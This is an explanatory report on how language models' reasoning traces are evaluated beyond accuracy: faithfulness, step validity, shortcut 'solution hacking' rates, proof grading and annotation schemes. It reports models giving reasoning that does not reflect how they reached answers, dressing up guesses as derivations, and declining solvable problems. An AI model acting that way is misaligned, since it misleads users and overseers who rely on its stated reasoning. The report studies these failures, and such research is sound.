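# Evaluating the reasoning of language models beyond accuracy: coherence, faithfulness and agreement with human rationales

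## Reasoning traces and the questions asked of them

A large language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time, using patterns it learned from a vast body of writing. Most current models write out some working before they answer a problem, and researchers call this working a reasoning trace, or a chain of thought. A trace consists of steps, usually single sentences or numbered lines, and leads to a final answer that anyone with an answer key can mark right or wrong. Comparisons of models mostly report only accuracy, the share of final answers that are correct. A model that answers 90 out of 100 problems correctly has an accuracy of 90%, regardless of what its traces contain.

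Evaluating a model's reasoning means judging its reasoning trace as well as its answer, and a trace can fail in several unrelated ways. A step can misstate the problem, contain an arithmetic error, or use a number that has no basis in the problem or the earlier steps. A trace can also be entirely correct but have played no part in producing the answer.

### Why researchers evaluate traces

Accuracy is weak evidence of reasoning ability, because a model can reach a right answer without working anything out. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov et al., 2026) cites a question from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam for language models, that asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. Someone who has met the term "appeal to ignorance" can answer at once, but the term cannot be derived by reasoning. Exposure to similar problems also makes arithmetic a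 weaker test. A model that has seen three school word problems may have to reason its way through a fourth, but the paper argues that after ten thousand, it may only need to complete a familiar pattern. Outsiders can seldom look inside the leading models to check whether an answer came from reasoning, so they examine the reasoning trace.

A trace can also show where a solution went wrong. *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy*, which introduced the step-scoring method ReasonEval, identifies logical errors and unnecessary steps as faults that marking only the final answer misses. These faults matter most when a person or program uses the steps themselves, as when a student learns from them or an agent (a model that acts through software tools) bases its next action on an intermediate result. A wrong step can then do harm even if the final answer is right.

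Developers also use scores on traces to get better answers. The survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) describes two main ways. In best-of-N selection, the model writes N traces for the same question and a scoring program keeps the one it rates highest. In reinforcement learning, the score is used as a reward, and training makes high-scoring traces more likely. A bad score is then worse than no score, because the model learns to do whatever raises it. For example, if longer traces score higher, the model learns to write longer traces, whether or not its reasoning improves.

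Some people read a trace to decide whether to trust the answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought methods from 2024 and 2025 and had GPT-4o classify what each one claimed. About 21.7% based a method or a safety argument on the assumption that the trace shows how the model computed its answer, as did 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI. These figures are estimates from excerpts, and the medical sample is small, but many systems evidently rely on that assumption.

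### One question, five traces

Maya buys 4 pens at £3 each and pays with £20. How much change does she get? The answer is £8. Below are five traces a model might write, with notes where relevant on how the model actually reached its answer.

| Trace | Steps | Answer | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 × 3 = 12. 20 − 12 = 8. | £8 | The model calculated the answer in this way. |
| B | 4 × 3 = 14. 20 − 14 = 8. | £8 | Two errors cancel. |
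| C | Each pen costs £2. 4 × 2 = 8. 20 − 8 = 12. | £12 | The price is wrong; the arithmetic is right. |
| D | 4 × 3 = 12. 20 − 12 = 8. | £8 | The prompt also contained a note giving the answer as £8, and the model copied it. Had the note given £9, the model would have answered £9. |
| E | 20 − 12 = 8. | £8 | Nothing explains the 12. |

By accuracy, C fails and the other four are equals. Yet C contains a single slip, a misread price, while both calculations in B are wrong. (Traces like B, with invalid steps and a right answer, are easy to find on hard problems.)

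### The criteria

Lee and Hockenmaier found that earlier work had judged reasoning traces by overlapping criteria with inconsistent names, and they sorted these criteria into factuality, validity, coherence and utility. One step can fail several of them.

Factuality is agreement with reliable sources. One part of it, groundedness, is agreement with the question and any documents supplied with it. If a document gives Einstein's birth year as 1879, a step that says he was born in 1789 is ungrounded. In mathematics, a grounded step uses the numbers and conditions in the question. Trace C is ungrounded because it doesn't use the pens' actual price of £3. The rest of factuality concerns facts that the model must supply from its training, which Lee and Hockenmaier call parametric knowledge. If Maya wanted her change in pence, for example, the trace would have to use the fact that a pound is 100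 pence.

A step is valid if it follows from the question and the earlier steps without a logical or arithmetical error. For commonsense questions, researchers tend to define validity through entailment (explained at the end of this section), though some require only that the step not contradict what came before. In mathematics, validity mostly means correct calculation. Both steps of trace B are invalid. Trace C is harder to judge because its calculations are correct but use a misstated price. It seems fairest to count that error once, against groundedness, and treat the calculations as valid. But Lee and Hockenmaier note that it is often unclear whether a step that relies on an earlier mistake should also count as a mistake, and a stricter marker could reasonably fail all of C.

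In a coherent trace, everything a step relies on has already appeared, and the steps do not contradict one another. Trace E is incoherent because it uses the number 12 without deriving it first, but the subtraction is still valid because a reader can deduce 12 from the question. How much a writer may leave out is partly a matter of taste, and Lee and Hockenmaier regard coherence as more subjective than the other criteria. For example, they note that one dataset treats the step "A part of something is present in that something" as necessary and another does not.

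A step has utility if it helps to reach the right answer. Researchers measure utility in several ways, which give different results for trace B. One method compares the trace with a known solution, and B fails because no correct solution contains 4 × 3 = 14. A second method has the model continue from a given step many times and counts how often it reaches the right answer. The step 4 × 3 = 14 would probably score badly here too, since a model that subtracts correctly from there gets the wrong answer, £6. The method that takes the least work checks only the trace's final answer, and by that measure B is as useful as A. Lee and Hockenmaier call steps of this kind invalid but useful. They also judge that a step lacks utility if removing it leaves the reasoning unaffected.

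Faithfulness, the fifth criterion, is a relation between the trace and the model. A trace is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. Trace D is unfaithful because the answer came from the note, and the arithmetic played no part in producing it.

| Trace | Groundedness | Validity | Coherence | Utility | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | passes | passes | passes | passes | passes |
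| B | passes | fails | passes | depends on the method | unknown |
| C | fails | passes | passes | fails | unknown |
| D | passes | passes | passes | passes | fails |
| E | passes | passes | fails | passes | unknown |

The wording of B, C and E does not show whether they are faithful. In B, the model may have made two arithmetic mistakes, in which case the trace records its reasoning accurately. Or it may have reached 8 some other way and written steps that happen to end there. Barez and colleagues describe a similar pattern, which they call silent error correction. In their example, a model gives the hypotenuse of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value, 13, in a later step without mentioning the change.

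### Why the text alone cannot settle faithfulness

Traces A and D consist of the same words, but A is faithful and D is not. A score computed only from the question and the trace has the same input in both cases, so it gives the same result (or the same spread of results, if the scorer is partly random). No score of this kind can therefore measure faithfulness, whether the scorer is a formula, a mathematician or a very capable language model.

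Showing the scorer the note as well would justify suspicion that the model copied the answer, but a model can be given the answer and still do the calculation. To find out whether it did, an evaluator has to get evidence from the model itself by rerunning it with a different figure in the note, altering a step to see whether the answer changes, or examining the model's internal activations.

The argument still allows for statistical clues to unfaithfulness. Some unfaithful traces look odd, like the one with the hypotenuse. Barez and colleagues suggest training a classifier on pairs of traces, one that the model used and one that only looks plausible, in the hope that their language differs. They concede that nobody knows whether such a classifier would learn anything meaningful. It might catch more unfaithful traces than chance, but it would still give A and D the same score.

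Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, reach a similar conclusion by way of a much simpler program. The Catalan numbers, a sequence that turns up in counting problems, begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. With C₀ = 1, each later number is a sum of products of the earlier ones:

Cₙ = C₀Cₙ₋₁ + C₁Cₙ₋₂ + … + Cₙ₋₁C₀

Each Catalan number after the first is a sum of products of earlier ones, so 42 is 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1. A program that computes them this way needs every number it has printed to get the next one. But the list "1, 1, 2, 5, 14" does not explain how the program computed 42, because it leaves out the sums, and a program that read the numbers from a stored table would print the same list. Levy and colleagues think of a reasoning trace similarly, as intermediate results that the model needs to continue, with the computation between them not shown.

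They also claim, without qualification, that traces are not faithful explanations. That claim depends on the experimental evidence they cite, because the Catalan example shows only that a reader cannot tell the method from the output. The program may have worked exactly as a reader would guess. Barez and colleagues, who are skeptical of traces as explanations, discuss the view that models need their written steps to solve hard problems, and they accept that faithfulness may have to be judged task by task.

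### Two meanings of faithfulness

The word "faithfulness" causes confusion in this literature because it has more than one meaning. According to Lee and Hockenmaier, it most often means that the generated text is logically consistent with the question or the earlier steps, which combines groundedness and validity. *FACT-E*, by Sun, Zuo and colleagues, uses it in roughly this way, for whether one step implies the next. In this sense, trace B is unfaithful and trace D is perfectly faithful. If the word instead means that a trace accurately represents the model's internal reasoning, D is unfaithful and B could be either. A claim of improved faithfulness is therefore hard to interpret unless it is clear which meaning is intended.

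Lee and Hockenmaier classify the internal meaning as coherence because they consider an answer unfaithful when the previous steps do not support it. This seems to be a mistake, because the steps of trace D fully support £8 and would therefore pass a coherence test. Since "groundedness" and "validity" already cover the relation between a trace and the question, it is better to keep "faithfulness" for the relation between the trace and the model.

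Barez and colleagues break faithfulness in this sense into four conditions:

- Causal relevance: altering a step should be able to alter the answer. If a step can be replaced by its negation and the answer stays the same, the step was irrelevant.
- Causal dependence: the answer must actually come from the stated reasoning.
- Completeness: the trace must disclose every factor that was critical to the answer, though it need not record every internal operation.
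- Soundness: the steps must meet the normal standards of correct reasoning.

Trace D fails the first three conditions. Changing 12 to 13 leaves the answer at £8, because the answer came from the note, which the trace never mentions. Barez and colleagues call the four conditions jointly necessary, yet they also say that soundness is not strictly required, because a model can itself reason incorrectly. Nwadike and colleagues separate soundness from faithfulness, so a trace may reflect what the model relied on and still be wrong. Separating them is better, because someone debugging a model wants an accurate record of its mistakes.

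Real models do produce such mismatches. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers traced the internal features that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku used to add 36 and 59. Part of the computation was a kind of lookup for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding digits and carrying the one.

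Faithfulness may also come in degrees. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) point out that any explanation simplifies what it explains, so a critic can always find a case where the two diverge. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is, and for which models, tasks or inputs. Nobody has a direct measure of this. According to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers rely on proxies that make different assumptions, and the results can vary across tasks and models.

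### Plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg wrote about explanations of model predictions in general, before chain-of-thought prompting became common. Their main complaint was that researchers confused faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. Their later paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), adds that an explanation can be plausible whether or not it is faithful and whether or not the model was right. Traces A and D are equally plausible, and a hurried reader might well be satisfied with B because the answer looks right.

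Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that researchers should not test faithfulness by asking people to rate explanations, because raters who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Measuring whether explanations help people do a task does not test faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words in the input when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon do better at their task because sensible-looking highlights would accompany right answers, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model decided.

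An unfaithful explanation is most dangerous when someone acts on it. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasons. They suggest that an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case. Such an explanation can still be useful, however. Barez and colleagues consider a model that gets a diagnosis by copying from similar cases in its training data and then justifies it from textbook medicine. A doctor can check the textbook argument on its merits, largely regardless of its origin, but can't learn from it when the copying will go wrong.

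### Entailment and NLI models

Many automatic tests of validity and groundedness rely on entailment. In logic, premises entail a conclusion if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are. Natural language inference (NLI) applies this idea to everyday language. A system is given a text, called the premise, and a sentence, called the hypothesis. It must decide whether the hypothesis is true (entailment), false (contradiction) or indeterminate (neutral), as *Neuro-Symbolic Contrastive Learning for Cross-domain Inference* (2025) describes the three outcomes. Suppose the premise is "Maya buys 4 pens at £3 each and pays with £20". Then "Maya buys some pens" is an entailment, "Maya pays with £10" is a contradiction, and "Maya buys the pens for her brother" is neutral, because the premise doesn't say who the pens are for.

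An NLI model is a classifier, usually much smaller than a chatbot, trained on human-labelled examples to assign these labels. To check a trace, an evaluator gives the model the question or the earlier steps as the premise and the next step as the hypothesis. There are several ways to compute a score from the resulting labels or their probabilities.

The annotators, however, labelled the examples using their own judgement rather than formal logic. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015), which introduced a standard training set called SNLI, prints sample hypotheses with five annotators' labels beside each. One hypothesis, about a happy woman in a fairy costume, received three votes for neutral, one for entailment and one for contradiction, and was recorded as neutral. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026)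 calls this "entailment by democracy". Labelling by vote is a sensible way to study how people use language, but it is a less reliable standard for judging a proof.

Arithmetic is also difficult for these models. *Entailed Between the Lines* (2025) separates explicit entailments, which follow from the wording, from implied ones, which need an extra step such as logical reasoning or world knowledge. It found that existing NLI benchmarks contain a disproportionate share of explicit entailments. "Maya buys some pens" is explicit, whereas "Maya gets £8 change" is implied because the reader has to multiply and subtract first. Most of the steps worth checking in a mathematical trace are implied in this way.

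## How often correct answers rest on faulty reasoning

Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, looked for guesses and similar shortcuts in 3,528 solutions that eleven models wrote to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Depending on the model, between 8.2% and 44.1% of the right answers came from a shortcut, which they call solution hacking.

### What counts as solution hacking

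A solution is a hack if its final answer is right but, at an essential step, the model used a shortcut in place of the reasoning that the problem tests. Ren and colleagues allow any method that experts in the field would accept, whether or not it matches the reference solution. They apply three tests:

- Targeted crux: the shortcut replaces a step that the problem is there to test. Guessing an incidental value along the way does not count.
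- Capability bypass: the shortcut avoids the relevant skill and is not just another way of using it.
- Derivational support: the written reasoning fails to establish the answer and shows only that a candidate fits some of the conditions.

One chemistry problem asked for the identity of a thallium salt that is 81% metal by mass. The model recalled thallium sulfate, checked that it is 81% thallium, and stopped. This solution is a hack because it didn't rule out other salts, such as thallium carbonate (87%) or thallium nitrate (77%), by calculating their percentages. A solution to a similar problem about a different metal also tested candidates, but it wasn't a hack because the model first derived an equation from the data, then tried iron and used the same equation to rule out the other candidates.

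Search and enumeration can be valid methods, since checking every possible case proves a result. Ren and colleagues agree, and judge whether a step is legitimate by its role in the solution. Trying out roots of an equation is legitimate if trial is an accepted method and the search covers every possibility. Citing a theorem is legitimate unless the problem was to derive it. Numerical calculation can confirm a result that the model has already derived, but it can't replace an analytical derivation that the problem requires.

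This reply does not settle some hard cases, including Ren and colleagues' main example from mathematics. The task is to find the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model estimated that the primes must be near 200,162, tested the odd numbers around there, and multiplied runs of primes until one matched. Ren and colleagues say this fails all three tests. But a whole number has only one factorisation into primes, so finding six primes with the right product proves the answer. The search is a hack only if the problem's author wanted a particular kind of number theory. Some of the measured rate therefore depends on a judgement about what the exam was for.

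For the same reason, the idea doesn't apply to questions that test recall. An early version of the detector flagged 75.5% of solutions to general-knowledge questions, which are meant to be answered from memory.

### The measured rates

Ren and colleagues had 21 experts with PhDs label 300 solutions by GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to provide a human standard. One expert labelled each solution blind. The experts called 35.2% of the solutions hacks. The share was 45.9% in mathematics, 33.0% in chemistry and 26.5% in physics. The researchers deliberately filled the sample with solutions that an automatic detector had flagged, so the 35.2% is not an estimate of how common hacking is.

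The larger comparison used an improved detector, in which the same three models vote on each solution, but never on solutions they wrote themselves. It flagged 2.2% of solutions to easy textbook problems, 28.3% at Olympiad level, and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many academic fields. These percentages include shortcuts that led to wrong answers as well as right ones, because the detector doesn't take into account whether an answer is right. They also pool strong models with weak ones like GPT-4.1. With only the strongest current model from each family, the rates are 2.2%, 16.1% and 26.3%.

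Factors other than difficulty also affect how often correct answers rest on faulty reasoning. The detector flagged 42% of solutions to the mathematics questions in Humanity's Last Exam but only 16% on PHYBench, a physics set also among the hardest. Ren and colleagues tentatively suggest that whole-number answers are easier to guess and check than the formulas PHYBench asks for.

They call all their ratios lower bounds because the detector undercounts hacks. On the expert-labelled solutions, it found 63 of the 103 hacks (61%) and wrongly flagged 32 of the 190 clean solutions, so it flagged 95 solutions in total, fewer than the 103 hacks the experts found.

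The published ratios are probably too low, but they are not guaranteed lower bounds. If those error rates held everywhere, false alarms would outnumber misses wherever fewer than about 30% of solutions were hacks, which may well be true of the better models. But the rates come from a sample with an unusual number of suspicious solutions, and the detector flagged almost nothing on easy problems. When Ren and colleagues corrected an earlier detector's counts for the way they had drawn the sample, the estimates for the three models also rose, from 31% to about 37% in mathematics, from 13% to 22% in physics and from 21% to 38% in chemistry.

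### Derivation-adjusted accuracy

Ren and colleagues use the detector to adjust accuracy for hacks. Derivation-adjusted accuracy (DAA) is the share of all solutions that are both right and not hacked. The share of right answers that came from hacks is then (accuracy − DAA) ÷ accuracy.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has an accuracy of 48.1% and a DAA of 38.0%, so about 21% of its right answers were hacks. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has a lower accuracy (46.9%) but a higher DAA (41.7%), because only 11% of its right answers were hacks.

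| Model | Accuracy (%) | Right answers that were hacks (%) | DAA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1 | 21.0 | 38.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 46.9 | 11.0 | 41.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 45.7 | 23.9 | 34.8 |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 45.6 | 17.8 | 37.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0 | 8.2 | 40.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0 | 21.2 | 33.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37.4 | 19.5 | 30.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0 | 23.7 | 26.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 19.6 | 19.0 | 15.8 |
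| DeepSeek V3.2 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 11.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1 | 44.1 | 5.7 |

The change in first place between accuracy and DAA is suggestive but not firm. With about 320 solutions per model, GPT-5.5's lead in accuracy is roughly four problems and Kimi K3's lead in DAA is roughly twelve. Gemini's 8.2% also makes it look better than it should. Gemini is one of the three judges and doesn't judge its own solutions, so both of the others must agree before one counts as a hack. All three judges assessed GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3, so those two can be compared on the same terms.

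Ren and colleagues say that weaker models inflate their scores more. The two least accurate models clearly do, but among the other nine, the share of correct answers that were hacked has no obvious relation to accuracy. Newer versions of a model usually take fewer shortcuts, but a single outside judge flagged 35.2% of Claude Opus 4.8's solutions, compared with 20.4% of Opus 4.7's.

Ren and colleagues told three of the models not to use shortcuts and let them decline a problem instead. The strictest wording made a model commit to a method in advance and mark its guesses. Under this wording, the models declined 22.5% of the problems, and accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3% while DAA fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%. Most of the lost accuracy had therefore come from shortcuts, which suggests that the models couldn't solve those problems properly. But the instruction also led them to decline some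 problems they could solve, especially in physics, where DAA fell from 26.7% to 20.9%. With a milder version that allowed exhaustive search, overall DAA was 35.1%, slightly above the original 34.7%.

### How a false step can leave the answer right

A false step is an unreliable sign of a hack, because honest derivations often contain one and a hack can have none. When Ren and colleagues ran a step-by-step error checker on solutions with right answers, it passed 14.7% of the hacks and flagged 53.0% of the solutions that were not hacks. In ProcessBench, a test set for error detection, human annotators marked an error in 51.8% of the right-answer traces on the Olympiad-level problems of Omni-MATH. How much these errors matter depends on how they affected the rest of the solution.

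*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) sorts the errors in 24 such traces, found among 237 physics solutions. In eight, the model made the error while exploring an idea or repaired it before concluding. In seven, the error was in an additional claim that the question didn't ask for. Another seven contained numerical or algebraic slips that were too small to change the conclusion or were in steps that didn't affect it. Only two traces lacked a valid argument for the answer. One of them answered a question about how a mute on the bridge of a violin changes the parameters of a physical model, including whether a quantity called f₂ goes up or down. The language model's argument was wrong, but its answer that f₂ goes down was right because the mute's added mass lowers f₂.

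Two cases out of 24 are too few to estimate a rate, and the study's annotators disagreed most about exploratory reasoning. Still, the sorting suggests that counting every trace with an error greatly overstates how many correct answers depend on an error.

Errors can also cancel, as in the earlier example where 4 × 3 = 14 and 20 − 14 = 8. Some questions don't require an exact value, so a model can get a quantity wrong and still be right about whether it exceeds a threshold, and a rough calculation can be enough to pick the correct option in a multiple-choice test.

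In other traces, the model recalls the answer instead of deriving it. One physics problem in Ren and colleagues' study was to find the shape of a hanging elastic rope of zero natural length. The model got stuck on the tension, recalled that the shape was a parabola, and added a two-line justification. *GRACE* (2026) finds the same thing in tasks where a model must reason from supplied text. It calls a step unfaithful if the text does not support it, which this report calls a lack of groundedness. Of the traces with at least one such step, 49.5% still reached the right answer. In some, the model ignored the text and used a memorized fact that happened to agree with it. In others, it corrected its mistake.

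Training affects how often models recover in this way. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to look for reasoning failures in traces by small open models. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, models trained to write long traces still got the right answer in 40.8% of the traces with a detected failure, compared with 17.8% for ordinary chat models. On the logic test LogiQA2, the long-trace models had the lower rate, at 11.1% compared with 24.5%. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues call this the recovery rate, but it also includes answers that were right by luck, because one of the failures GPT-4o looked for is a "lucky guess", which by definition ends in a right answer.

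Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, gave four models the correct answer in advance. Automatic scores for the quality of their reasoning rose slightly on one reading-comprehension set and showed no consistent change on another or on a set of inference questions. Ling and colleagues conclude that the flaws lie in how models structure their reasoning. The evidence is weaker than this conclusion requires, since the scores may be too crude to register an improvement, but it gives no support to the idea that knowing the correct answer leads models to reason soundly.

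### Errors that the answer never used

Errors are harder to interpret in long traces because the model often tries an approach, abandons it and starts again. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) maps these detours by turning each trace into a graph. Each node is a step, and each edge links an earlier step to a later one that, for example, builds on, checks or contradicts it. An evaluator can then follow the edges from a false step to see whether they lead to the final answer.

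They built graphs for 1,260 traces containing about 248,000 steps. The traces came from three reasoning models (QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-oss-120B) and two models without special reasoning training (DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct). The questions came from AIME 2024 (an American mathematics contest), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and ArgKP (debating topics). A judge can mark steps as logically right or wrong only in the AIME and GPQA-Diamond traces.

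In the reasoning models, 79.6% of the erroneous steps had no path to the final answer, 6.0% fed into a correct answer, and 14.4% fed into a wrong one. Of the erroneous steps that did feed into an answer, then, about three in ten fed into a correct one.

The model caught many of the unused errors. In one trace, it put the mass of an ethoxy group (a small cluster of atoms) at 31, recalculated it as 45, and used 45 to choose its answer. On average, models checked a recent step like this 19.1 times per trace and a complete answer 6.1 times. When they explicitly corrected something, the share of valid steps rose from 64% before the correction to 84% after. Some false statements are deliberate, such as the assumption that a writer expects to refute in a proof by contradiction.

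The percentages are shares of errors, including errors from traces that ended in wrong answers, so they don't measure what share of correct answers rests on a false step. They also depend on language models to mark the steps and draw the edges. On traces that people had annotated by hand, the best model's edges had an F1 score of 0.646, where 1 means the model found every edge and added no false ones. A missing edge can make an error look unused when the model relied on it. But with a figure as high as 79.6%, a great many edges would have to be missing to overturn the main finding.

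A path in the graph also shows only that steps are connected in the text. Lee and colleagues compared their edges with an estimate of how strongly each step influenced later ones inside QwQ-32B. The estimate predicted the edges little better than linking each step to the ones just before it. An error that later steps don't appear to use may still have affected the model.

### Grading whole proofs

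Proof problems test reasoning more directly than problems with only a final answer to check, because the argument itself is marked. Most models did badly on them in 2025. For *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), four experts with Olympiad experience marked models' proofs for that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). The best score was 25%, although the models did well in contests that mark only the answer. Mahdavi and colleagues' *Brains vs. Bytes* (2025) used problems shortlisted for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). According to *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, that study found that when OpenAI's o1 gave a correct final answer, its full solution was correct only 12.5% of the time. The figure was 14.3% for o3-mini and zero for the other models.

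Part of this gap could arise because Olympiad proofs are harder than most answer-only problems. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) controls for difficulty by grading both the final answer and the proof in the same solutions. When a correct proof was also required, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell by only 8%, while o3's fell by almost 30%. Final-answer accuracy was therefore a better guide to Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning than to o3's.

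Newer models have closed much of the gap between correct answers and sound proofs in contest mathematics. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored 92.3% on final-answer problems and 98.2% on the USAMO 2026 proofs, with grading reviewed by people. But some strong models still scored lower on proofs than on final answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than GPT-5.4 on final answers (85.8% to 82.3%) but lower on proofs (74.4% to 95.2%). Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78.3% on final answers and 47.0% on proofs. The paper warns against ranking models by contests as small as the USAMO, which has only six problems.

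Later in 2026, Claude Fable 5 solved all six IMO problems in tests reported in the *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026). A proof earned seven points if the argument was complete and none if an essential step lacked proof. A different model audited each proof, and three past IMO medallists reviewed the audits. None of the eighteen runs by weaker models solved Problem 3.

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes another system, based on Nvidia's Nemotron models. Official IMO graders gave it 30 out of 42, one point above the gold-medal cutoff. It earned full marks on four problems but only one point on each of the other two, although language models acting as graders had given it credit for both.

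A simpler way to catch bad proofs is to ask for a proof of a false statement, since any proof must then contain an error. *Beyond Benchmarks* did this with 87 statements adapted from the abstracts of recent mathematics papers. A model passed if it identified the statement as false or reported that it had no proof. GPT-5.5 passed on 71.7% of them, GPT-5.4 on 37.7% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 4.5%. High marks on Olympiad proofs, where the statement is always true, therefore did not guarantee that a model would detect a false one.

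Unjustified solutions can be rated higher on style than sound ones. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) compares the style of models' proofs, normally using only fully correct ones. When it included every solution with a correct final answer, Gemini 3 Flash's ratings improved, apparently because of solutions that reached the answer without justifying it.

How many proofs count as faulty also depends on the marking standard. In 2026, experts graded AI solutions to research problems for the second round of the First Proof test. According to Scientific American, they accepted a proof as basically correct if its flaws were minor and probably easy to fix, much as a journal accepts a paper with minor revisions, though some solutions were still borderline. The *AutoFyn Technical Report* uses a stricter rule, under which even a small gap of this kind would reduce a proof's mark to zero if it occurred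 at an essential step.

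## How people annotate reasoning steps

Marking standards matter as much for single steps as for whole proofs. People who label a reasoning trace need a scheme that defines what a step is and what makes it wrong. Developers later test automatic scorers against these labels, so weaknesses in the labels also weaken the tests. *ROSCOE* (Golovneva, Chen and colleagues, 2022) and *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024), which presents the REVEAL dataset, both provide detailed schemes.

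### Choices in a labelling scheme

Annotating a trace first requires dividing it into steps. Jacovi and colleagues used a program to split each trace into sentences and treated each sentence as a step. In the physics study *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, the models numbered their own steps as they wrote. The choice of unit affects the results. "4 × 3 = 14, so Maya gets £6" is one faulty step if steps are sentences, but a faulty multiplication and a correct subtraction if steps are calculations. The unit is even less obvious for agents, where it could be a sentence, a command to a software tool or a whole task passed to another model. In *Annotrace*, Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues (2026) complain that every study of agent failures builds its own throwaway labelling tool, and that annotators are unsure which unit to use.

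Any sensible annotation scheme counts a false equation as an error, but schemes differ on whether missing justification is one. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* doesn't count an unproved but plausible claim as an error. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which covers 1,860 steps of solutions to Olympiad-level problems, fails any step that relies on a result the solution hasn't properly stated and justified. Each rule suits its material, because an Olympiad proof is supposed to be complete, while the physics questions in the first study ask only for a value. A trace with gaps but no false statements would pass under the first rule and fail under the second, so error rates from the two studies are not comparable.

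Annotators can mark every error or only the first. Marking only the first is quicker and avoids judging steps that build on a mistake. The physics annotators marked only the first. In an example from their instructions, the problem has a body falling from height R, but the trace uses 2R from step 2 onward. The annotator must record step 2, even though a separate mistake in step 7 determines the final number. The study used this rule because finding the error that caused a wrong answer requires a further and less reliable judgement.

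*CodeTracer* (2026) asks annotators to identify the earliest decision responsible for a coding agent's failure. They start from a failed test and work backwards, asking at each point which earlier decision led there. The resulting label is more useful to someone fixing the agent, but the method needs a visible failure to start from.

Annotators who label every step need a rule for steps that reason correctly from an earlier wrong result. Suppose a trace reads "4 × 3 = 14. 20 − 14 = 6." The table shows how five schemes, including one from *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), a study of puzzles, would treat the subtraction.

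| Scheme | Treatment of "20 − 14 = 6" |
|---|---|
| Pandit and colleagues | Wrong, because it derives from a mistake |
| Golovneva and colleagues | No arithmetic error, because annotators judge each calculation alone |
| Jacovi and colleagues | Undefined, because it follows an incorrect logical step |
| *PHANTOM RECALL* | "Cascading error", a separate label |
| *The Answer Is Not the Argument* | No label, because annotators record only the first error |

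The strict rule used by Pandit and colleagues lowers the share of correct steps because one early error can cause every later step to be marked wrong. They chose it because a competition proof earns full marks only if all of it is correct. Under this rule, Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were correct throughout.

Annotators also need a rule for approaches that the model tries and drops. Under the physics rules, abandoning an approach is not an error, but a false statement made while trying it is. For example, if a model applies conservation of energy incorrectly and then gives up on it, the annotator marks an error even when nothing later depends on it. In *ARBOR*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) also judge the decision to abandon an approach, counting it as a failure if the approach could still have led to a solution and as justified if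 it could not.

### Nine error types

Golovneva and colleagues drew up their list of errors by reading explanations written by language models, mainly GPT-3. Five expert annotators then labelled 965 traces from five datasets covering school arithmetic, reading comprehension, commonsense questions and inference between sentences. The examples below use Maya's pens, and the counts are totals across the five datasets.

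| Error type | Meaning | Example | Traces with the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing step | Lacks information needed for the right answer | The trace stops at 4 × 3 = 12 | 396 |
| Factuality | Contradicts the question | "Maya buys 5 pens" | 165 |
| Coherency | Steps conflict, or a conclusion lacks support | "She has £8 left. She has nothing left." | 159 |
| Redundancy | Adds information that the answer doesn't need | "Maya has more than one pen" | 86 |
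| Commonsense | Gets general knowledge wrong | "£1 is 10 pence" | 85 |
| Grammar | Uses faulty or unnatural language | "She get £8" | 31 |
| Hallucination | Adds irrelevant or wrong information | "Her brother pays for one pen" | 27 |
| Repetition | Restates an earlier step | "The pens cost £12", after 4 × 3 = 12 | 10 |
| Arithmetic | Miscalculates | 4 × 3 = 14 | 10 |

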